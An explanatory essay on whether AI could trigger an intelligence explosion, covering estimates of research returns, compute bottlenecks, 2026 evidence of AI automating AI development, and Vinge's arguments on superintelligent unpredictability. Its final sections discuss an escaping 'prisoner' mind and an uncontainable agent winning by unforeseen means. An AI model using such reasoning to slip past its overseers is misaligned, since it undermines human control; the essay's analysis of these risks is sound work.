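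Yudkowsky argued for a value well above 1. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not become drastically harder to produce. Humans have also never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could make equivalent improvements to itself. He admitted that the evolutionary comparison was "incredibly oversimplified". It also stops at the human level, and nobody knows whether the next steps up are as easy.

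### Do the tasks get harder faster than the researchers get better?

In his 1998 comments on Vinge's essay, Hanson gave several examples of improvement that does not accelerate. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable things first, so the benefit of each extra year eventually shrinks. Average IQ scores rose at a steady pace over the twentieth century. Computers had made engineers much "smarter" for decades, but Moore's law didn't speed up, because their design tasks became harder too. He also argued that making thinking cheaper once would raise economic output once but not permanently speed up its growth.

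The philosopher Max More raised a different doubt in the same exchange. People already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists have not used it to make anyone drastically more intelligent, so he doubted that a machine of the same level would do better. He expected improvement to continue over years, decades or even centuries, as "a Surge, not a Singularity". Yudkowsky's point about reinvestment is a good answer to the first part of this argument. Researchers can copy software and try out a thousand altered versions overnight, which cognitive scientists can't do with their own brains. But this doesn't establish how large the gains would be, so More could still be right about the surge.

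Thorstad generalizes these doubts by comparing research to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and those that remain are deeper and harder to fool. In the 1950s, for example, drug companies produced over forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they produced fewer than one. Machines may be better at handling large amounts of knowledge, but Thorstad argues that they too would find discoveries harder to make as the easy ones run out.

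His best-known example comes from Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, who found in 2020 that the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Companies kept Moore's law going only by putting in far more people and money.

But the same figures show how an explosion could happen despite such a decline. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over those 43 years. Research effort grew about eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. The number of transistors therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, so r for chips is about 5. Chip research did not explode, because better chips did not do the research. Companies had to hire engineers to do it, and the supply of engineers does not double each time the number of transistors does.

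This calculation doesn't show that r for AI is 5, or even above 1. A chip with twice as many transistors isn't necessarily twice as useful to a researcher, and Thorstad's argument about measurement is strongest here. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, shows the same pattern in more than thirty years of computer chess ratings.

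A straight line can be misleading, however. On the chess scale, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64% of the time, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again, so a steady rise in the rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Neither scale is the correct measure of intelligence. Machine succession depends on how much faster research goes when the machine doing it improves, which chess ratings don't measure.

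Thorstad also criticises Chalmers's use of Turing to support the proportionality thesis. The example comes from the beginning of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that high growth would last through many generations. He is less convincing when he treats diminishing returns as a reason to think it would not last, because r can be above 1 even while ideas get harder to find.

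### Estimates for AI software

Researchers have better data on ordinary software than on the most advanced AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and two colleagues as the most detailed on returns to software research. The study's estimates allow for r above 1 but are not conclusive. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of machines reaching a high level of general ability.

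Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this question in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report for Forethought. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the report found that past software progress would not have sped up by itself with a fixed number of human researchers, so any acceleration has to come from AI adding to the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues are sceptical of attempts, including Eth and Davidson's, to specify exactly how human work, AI ability and computing power combine, because nobody understands well enough how AI researchers differ from human ones or how much more research extra intelligence brings.

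Newer estimates of r are mostly at or above 1. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if AI systems did all the research, r stayed in this range and nothing else got in the way.

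That date depends heavily on the starting pace. In the simple model, progress becomes ten times faster after 0.9r/((r − 1)g) years, where g is the natural logarithm of the factor by which software improves in the first year. If software starts out improving threefold a year, this takes 1.7 years when r is 1.9 and 4.9 years when r is 1.2. If it starts out improving tenfold a year, the times are 0.8 and 2.3 years. A year and a half is within this range, but it isn't a precise forecast.

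Cunningham and colleagues use a lower value, r ≈ 1, which they get by dividing the growth rate of *algorithmic efficiency* by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. One study found that it triples every year, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has also roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about ln 3/ln 3 = 1.

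Other studies of algorithmic efficiency would give very different values of r. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that training becomes about 2.5 times more efficient each year at the largest scale, which would put r at 0.8. A 2026 estimate by Ho, covering all the methods developers use to improve a model, is tenfold a year, which would put r at 2.1. Research effort is uncertain too, since AI companies don't publish how much they spend on each part of it. We therefore can't determine from the available data whether r is above or below 1.

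### When research has to wait for chips

Estimates of r based on past data may also be a poor guide to automated research, because human AI staff and the world's stock of AI chips have both grown about threefold a year. In a software explosion, the number of automated researchers would grow enormously while the number of chips stayed almost fixed.

Automated AI research needs chips to test ideas as well as to run the AI systems that come up with them. Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and only about 10% for final training runs. If every good idea needs a large experiment, a million AI systems doing research might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

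*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the answer depends on σ, the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. Suppose that useful research initially depends equally on thinking and experiments. A million times more thinking with the same number of experiments then only doubles useful research if σ is 0.5, but multiplies it by about 250,000 if σ is 2.

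When σ is below 1, research eventually runs at a fixed speed set by the chips. In the simple model with r at 1.25, each doubling would then take 74% longer than the last, so a doubling that took 12 months would be followed by one of 20.9 months and another of 36.4. Progress would slow down at the same r that earlier led to infinity in under eight years. The exception is if each discovery makes later ones so much easier that progress would explode even with a constant number of human researchers. There is little reason to believe this, since progress in other fields has needed ever more research effort.

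Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how AI companies responded to changes in the prices of labour and computing, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. Chan and colleagues think the limited data would rule out a software explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Experiments may not have to grow that fast, because researchers can already predict some results from very small ones, and AI systems might find better ways to do this. But researchers might learn little from small tests about what works at the largest scale.

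Gundlach and colleagues found that many improvements in algorithms help mainly when developers train very large models, which is another reason to think that chips matter. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is AI ability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T stays at 10, ability can never exceed 100, even if AI researchers discover algorithms a million times better.

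AI companies can use the revenue from more capable AI to buy more chips. This economic loop could restart growth, but the explosion would be slower than one driven by software alone because construction and investment take time.

### Has the loop become strong enough?

The simple model applies only once AI systems do all the research. Until then, people do much of the work, so an improvement in AI raises research effort by less than it would if AI did everything. For this stage, Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by the increase in AI ability from better algorithms and by the increase in research effort from more capable AI. If the product is above 1, growth speeds up even if the number of people and chips stays the same.

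The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI ability by combining the results of many tests into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, that gain has to double research effort to keep the pace steady, an increase of about 15% per point.

The actual figure seems to be lower than 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a company survey since then, engineers at Anthropic estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

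This is some evidence, though rough, that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration. If r were 2.1, as Ho's tenfold estimate implies, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would be enough. If the engineers were only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4% per point, which is too little under either threshold. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a survey of technical workers, so the lower figure is quite possible.

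The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and the newest systems probably add more. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Chan and colleagues accept that automation has not yet reached the threshold, but they think recent gains are probably getting close to it.

Crossing the threshold would not guarantee an explosion, because the three numbers can change afterward. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Progress would then stall until AI could also improve the other process, or people improved it. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a *growth spurt*.

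They think acceleration is most likely to begin in narrow skills where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run faster. AI systems might become far better at improving their own algorithms while making much less progress in science or business. Chalmers's argument has the same weakness, because it depends on gains in design ability leading to gains in the abilities people care about.

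In August 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times faster by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

Cunningham and colleagues are least sure how much one more point of ability adds to research effort. They suggest randomised trials that compare researchers using more capable systems with researchers using less capable ones. They also want AI companies to publish how much of their research spending goes to staff, to experiments and to the computing power that runs AI researchers.

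## How much of the work of building AI do AI systems do now?

By autumn 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and running many of the experiments at both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI. People still set the research priorities and decided what the next model should be.

Building AI includes writing code, running experiments, choosing research questions and deciding what to build. These tasks are easy to confuse, but AI systems can do nearly all of one and hardly any of another. The difference matters because a model counts as a successor only if an earlier AI did most of its design. An AI that only writes the code for an engineer's design has not done that, even if it writes all of the code.

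Most of the evidence comes from the companies, which choose what to publish and often use their own models to do the measuring. The main exception is METR, whose researchers studied Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks between August and October 2026.

### Writing code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared software in May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026). The share was a few percent before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% figure is probably a slight underestimate, because Anthropic can't trace every line Claude writes, and other automatic tools produced some of the rest. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code.

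The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of automation. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that nobody knows how to convert it into how much faster engineers work. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day and now has Claude write 80 of them, but spends all the time saved checking them. AI then writes 80% of the code, and the engineer gets no more done than before.

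The amount of code is more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much this increases research output. In one standard economic model, which weights code and all other work equally, eight times the code with the same amount of other work produces √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. Every model Kwa considered gave more than a twofold increase.

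But he had to assume that each line was as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Many at Anthropic thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by June 2026. If Claude also uses more lines for the same job, the true gain is smaller. Anthropic accepts that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

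Faster coding has also created a new delay, because people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit how fast the whole can go. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change. Judging by a test on old code, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused past failures of the claude.ai website.

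### Running experiments

Anthropic gives each new model the same small research task. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

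This result shows that the models have become far better at a task with a fixed goal and an automatic score, the kind of task where Cunningham and colleagues expected acceleration to begin. It doesn't mean that Claude can make real training 52 times faster, because the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

Anthropic also had a team of Claude agents work on the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. It scored results on a scale where 0% is the weak supervisor's own performance and 100% is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and used about $18,000 of computing.

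The agents designed all the experiments. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The agents also worked about ten times as many hours as the two researchers, if the researchers worked a normal week.

Agents have done much worse without a clear score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, but they are closer to ordinary research than a task with a fixed scoring scale.

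OpenAI says it has an "automated research intern". Its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system doesn't choose its tasks and often needs help with them. In the six months before the report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

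In November the company published an update, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), that estimated how often agents complete tasks without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

Success depends heavily on the kind of work. The figures below come from OpenAI's update and two news reports on it, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories that may include the narrower tasks in other rows.

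| Work | Success rate of agents on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Anthropic counts lines of code that Claude wrote with an engineer directing it, while OpenAI counts whole jobs that an agent finished alone. So Claude can write most of Anthropic's code even though agents do badly at writing some kinds of code by OpenAI's measure.

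Better agents may not explain all of the rise since March, because researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over. OpenAI's September report used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with unclear outcomes. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), read OpenAI's data on real research tasks as flat. The November figures make that reading harder to defend, unless a change in the mix of tasks explains most of the rise.

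OpenAI's researchers use agents far more than they did. iXBT reports that in October agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day. The figure for May was 0.5, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices. But these totals count time spent on failed tasks the same as time spent on successful ones.

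### Choosing research questions

Anthropic has tested a small part of research judgment, the choice of what to do next. It collected 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher took a wrong turn, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher chose better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

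This test favors the models, because it includes only moments when the researcher could have done better. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won about 20% of the time. Choosing the next step is also much easier than choosing a research question, and someone had already decided what each session was for.

OpenAI asked its researchers more directly who had come up with the core ideas behind its recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited people with every core idea they named, Infobae reports. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers working on pretraining, the first stage of training, said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had come up with the main idea alone, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a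 change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea.

These are a few people's recollections, and inventors may be reluctant to share credit with a tool. But the recollections fit OpenAI's usage data, in which high-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents wrote through August. OpenAI's researchers also think they are better than the agents at judging which ideas are worth testing, though one of them was not at all confident that this would last.

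AI systems can change how researchers choose which ideas to pursue, even if the systems don't choose well themselves. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Luisa Rodriguez, quotes an Anthropic researcher who said colleagues were finding promising directions because they could give Claude ten ideas and see which ones worked. Judgment matters less when testing a bad idea takes little of a researcher's time, but it still matters when experiments are large and chips are scarce.

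Anthropic argues that most progress in AI doesn't depend on brilliant ideas. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and the company says Claude is good at this. The argument is plausible for progress between breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. But Anthropic also accepts that nobody knows whether current training methods can produce good research judgment. If they can't, people will still have to choose which problems to work on.

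### Deciding what the next model should be

At OpenAI, people still decide which results to pursue and whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The *Technical primer* published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 30 November 2026 describes the same division of labor across the industry. In some projects, AI systems propose and test their own ideas, but people set the priorities and judge the results.

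One reason is that people control the chips. In August 2026, OpenAI put new security restrictions on work with Astra because the model might have had dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, and about 85% of the freed computing power went to work on other models. People had imposed the restrictions and had the authority to reassign the chips, though an AI system might have suggested how to use them.

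Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, described METR's conclusion in similar terms. He wrote that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026). By this standard, no leading model is yet a successor that AI designed on its own, although AI did much of the work of making these models.

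### What "leads" means in Anthropic's index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026, measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work from end to end under human supervision. Anthropic calls this level AL4. The share Claude led rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic did not rate any of the measured areas fully autonomous.

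The index is broader than a count of merged lines, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If those models overestimate how much Claude contributes, the index will be too high. A quarter of the work also may not account for a quarter of the progress, because Claude could lead many routine projects while people work on the few that decide whether a new model succeeds.

### How much faster AI makes progress

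Anthropic's employees report very large productivity gains from AI. The fourfold estimate that Cunningham and colleagues doubted came from a March 2026 poll about Mythos Preview. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by the autumn, employees using the most capable internal model thought it made them about twelve times as productive. These answers came from interviews and informal Slack polls.

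People often overestimate how much AI helps them, and the tasks they finish faster can be less valuable ones. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers reported a median threefold gain in speed but a much smaller gain in the value of their work. A company can also speed up much less than its employees do, because employees share chips and wait for the same training runs.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore looked at the models as well as the employees. The researchers had test scores for released and unreleased models and data on staffing and training compute, and they could interview about fifteen employees. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After allowing for other sources of uncertainty,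 METR's best guess was that the rate of improvement had doubled, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR thought they could not explain why it lasted. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If progress is 90% faster and AI accounts for 80% of that, AI alone would make progress about 72% faster, or about 1.7 times the old rate.

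The timing is one piece of evidence for this. Progress sped up at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, but a company that is growing quickly changes many other things in the same months.

The test scores also allow a smaller estimate. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at 1.4. He treated the improvement in Mythos, which came from a much larger training run than earlier models, as a one-off jump rather than a lasting change of pace.

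Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were the only part of METR's analysis that Anthropic had not redacted, and not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR's researchers say that the redacted evidence made them take the doubling more seriously. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster.

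OpenAI's figures make it look less likely that the pace of progress has doubled across the industry. iXBT reports that the company's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of the Epoch index. Epoch estimates progress since late 2024 at 14 points a year, so OpenAI's pace is only 17% higher. The periods overlap, which could hide some of the acceleration, but probably not a doubling. Part of Anthropic's improvement may have come from catching up with its rivals, a possibility METR also raised.

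### Anthropic's own warning line

Anthropic has committed to stronger security and closer monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one year. Judgments of how close it is to this threshold changed quickly during 2026. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was incapable of research and development in key areas. In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

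The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document released with the model in September, still found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR disagreed with the August assessment. Its researchers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models could plausibly have crossed the line already. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that they also thought the public report understated the acceleration. Rodriguez adds that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, and that Anthropic later said in a filing for its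 planned stock market listing that it had crossed the line.

This is the strongest evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, since the company had commercial and regulatory reasons to be careful about what it told investors. However, an explosion would require the pace to keep increasing, not just double once.

METR thinks the speed-up may already be increasing. It looked for shortages of computing power, data and ideas for better algorithms, and found none that seemed likely to stop further acceleration in the next year. The public can't check this finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and nobody knows whether research with less clear answers has sped up as much.

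### How soon AI might do the rest

In September 2026, more than twenty researchers published a paper on how close AI is to automating its own development. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Such forecasts assume that the length of the tasks AI can handle will keep growing at its recent pace. Anthropic puts the doubling time at about four months, down from seven.

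Even if this trend holds, it mainly tracks how much work AI can do once someone has set a goal. A system that can finish a three-month project might still choose poor projects. But a company with enough chips to run a hundred such projects at once might not need to choose very well.

METR's findings led some researchers to expect automation sooner. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies risks from AI, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. He now thinks superintelligence could arrive within one to two years. Shlegeris thinks there is about a one in three chance that AI companies build it within a year. Both forecasts require much more acceleration than METR measured.

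Anthropic thinks AI is more likely to automate much of the work while people continue to choose the directions and judge the results, but it doesn't rule out full recursive self-improvement, or a stall caused by limits on chips, energy or research judgment. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but the system it describes would work under human supervision. Good's machine would also have to do the supervisors' design work.

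## Why might a superintelligence be impossible to describe in advance?

Vinge first encountered the idea that people can't know beforehand what superintelligence will lead to as a problem in writing fiction. He had published a story in which a computer amplifies a chimpanzee's mind, and the important sequel would have been about the first amplified human. He once tried something similar, but the editor John Campbell rejected it, writing "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital's online reference work on AI alignment, quotes his account.

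By 1993, Vinge thought that other writers who dealt realistically with technology felt the same "opaque wall across the future". They had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable in the near future. In his 1983 *Omni* article, Vinge had joked that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

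A novelist's difficulty is weak evidence about forecasting, because novelists have to invent particular conversations, machines and plans, while forecasters can leave out nearly all of that. But Campbell's remark raises the question of why nobody can write down the thoughts of a mind better than their own.

### Goldfish, dogs and people

Vinge usually answered this question by comparing humans with other animals. In a 2008 interview, which Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he placed himself "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole that nobody outside can see past. He said a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon. In an earlier message, which Hanson (1998) forwarded as *Vinge on "horizon" v "singularity"*, he guessed that the Singularity would bring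 a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. People had been flexible enough to absorb earlier technologies, but he expected this change to be different in kind.

A goldfish could watch interviews for years and be no closer to understanding one, because it has no concept of a question or a word. If a superintelligence thinks with concepts that no human brain can hold, studying it harder will not help people understand it either.

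However, the analogy assumes that the gap between a superintelligence and us is like the gap between us and a goldfish, and there is some reason to doubt this. People have language and mathematics, which let them reason about things they cannot picture. Turing observed that a person with paper, pencil and rubber, and enough discipline, is in effect a universal computer. Such a person could in principle carry out every step of a machine's reasoning, which no goldfish could do. But they could do so without understanding the steps, and the work might take longer than the age of the universe.

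Animals also foresee more than they understand. A dog knows nothing about wages or supermarkets, but it expects dinner in the evening and is usually right. So even if the analogy is perfect, it shows only that people would not understand how a superintelligence gets things done, and they might still foresee some of the results.

Vinge thought this unpredictability might not matter if the transition takes years, because people may use the new technology to become more intelligent along the way. The roboticist Hans Moravec had told him in 1982 that he would not call the event a singularity, because "I intend to ride that curve". Vinge accepted that augmented people might cope easily with the change, but he doubted that they would still be the same people. A child contains everything the four-cell embryo was, but it seems odd to say that the embryo has simply moved on to better things. The claim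 that a superintelligence is unpredictable therefore applies to people with minds like ours today.

### Why speed is not enough

Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity (faster thinking) from strong superhumanity (better thinking). He illustrated the weak kind with a prisoner locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. During one of the masters' days, the prisoner has more than 2,700 years to think. Vinge concluded that the prisoner would find a way to escape, and the masters would probably not foresee it.

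But the prisoner's escape plan would be a human plan. If the prisoner left a diary, the masters could follow its reasoning, and with enough time they might have thought of the same plan themselves. Similarly, nobody outside a large research institute can guess what its thousand scientists will discover next year, but other scientists can understand the papers when they appear. Weak superhumanity therefore supports only the claim that people could not keep up with a faster mind, since they could still understand its work.

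The strong version of the unpredictability claim depends on strong superhumanity. Vinge imagined minds that communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit a problem. Ordinary ideas about what "it" wants or decides might not apply to such a mind. Vinge still described these minds, and he believed that thinking about strong superhumanity gave the best guesses about the world after the Singularity, which implies that some guesses are better than others.

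It isn't obvious that AI would reach the strong kind. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes a possible obstacle called the *abstraction barrier*, which is that AI systems that learn mainly from human writing might be limited to human concepts. Suppose developers trained a modern model on as much text as usual, but all the science in that text came from before Newton. Genewein and colleagues find it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

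If this barrier is real, AI systems might surpass people only through speed and memory, which is close to weak superhumanity. To get past it, a system would have to form new concepts from raw observations and test them against the physical world. Genewein and colleagues treat this as an open question, and the goldfish analogy depends on the answer.

### Predicting every move of a better player

Even if a superintelligence used only concepts we understand, we might be unable to predict what it would do. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, you could make those moves yourself and play as well as it did. You can't play that well, so you can't predict all its moves. LessWrong's *Event Horizon Thesis* likewise argues that anyone who could always predict a superintelligence's actions would also be superintelligent.

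The argument holds only under two conditions. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts it to domains too complicated for perfect play. This excludes noughts and crosses, which a child can learn to play perfectly, leaving no better strategy for a machine to find. The other condition is that the person predicts without a machine's help. A reader commenting on the same page objected that someone could get Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its calculations on paper. That is true, but it would take far too long to be useful. Running a second copy of the program would be quicker, but using this method to predict a superintelligence would require building it first.

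*Vingean uncertainty* is the inability to predict the exact actions of a more capable agent, even when its goal is known. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win at chess, but they could not foresee its moves. As they improved it, they could be less sure of its next move but more confident that it would win.

Arbital uses an imaginary opponent, RandomBlue, to show that these two kinds of uncertainty are separate. Suppose that Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a probability of 5%. RandomBlue picks its move at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is then the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought very unlikely, you should expect to lose even faster, because it has probably found something you missed, whereas the same move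 from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the argument into a formal impossibility result. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, counts an intelligent system as unpredictable if people who know its ultimate goals still can't reliably say exactly what it will do to reach them. His proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
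2. That person can make the same decisions, and is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
3. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The proof is much weaker than its title suggests. It rules out predicting every decision, but people could still predict many of them. When Deep Blue's king is in check and it has only one legal move, a beginner can predict that move. The second step also fails for someone who gets the decisions by running a copy of the program, since copying a grandmaster's moves does not make anyone a grandmaster. Most importantly, the proof concerns predicting exact actions, not their results.

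Yampolskiy accepts this last limit. He grants that statistical predictions can be better than chance, and that people can often foresee a system's overall behavior without knowing the steps. He still concludes that completely safe AI will always be impossible. That conclusion needs a further premise, that some of the actions people fail to predict would be dangerous. Unpredictable actions can be harmless, as a chess program's moves are.

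### From unknown moves to unknown outcomes

The chess program is harmless partly because the rules list everything it can do. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* in a domain when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. A strong chess program is uncontainable to a novice within the game, but easily containable outside it, because the novice knows that it won't reach out and knock over the board.

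A superintelligence acting in the wider world would not be limited to a list of legal moves, as a game-playing program is. Yampolskiy quotes a stronger version of the idea, in which the agent wins by means that people could not have invented and would not expect to work even if they saw them in advance. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated the options open to people in the twentieth, although their brains were the same. Human psychology might also contain weaknesses that nobody has discovered. These are good reasons to expect a superintelligence to use unfamiliar kinds of methods, as well as to surprise us in the details. But they are arguments from experience, so they make unpredictability likely without proving it.

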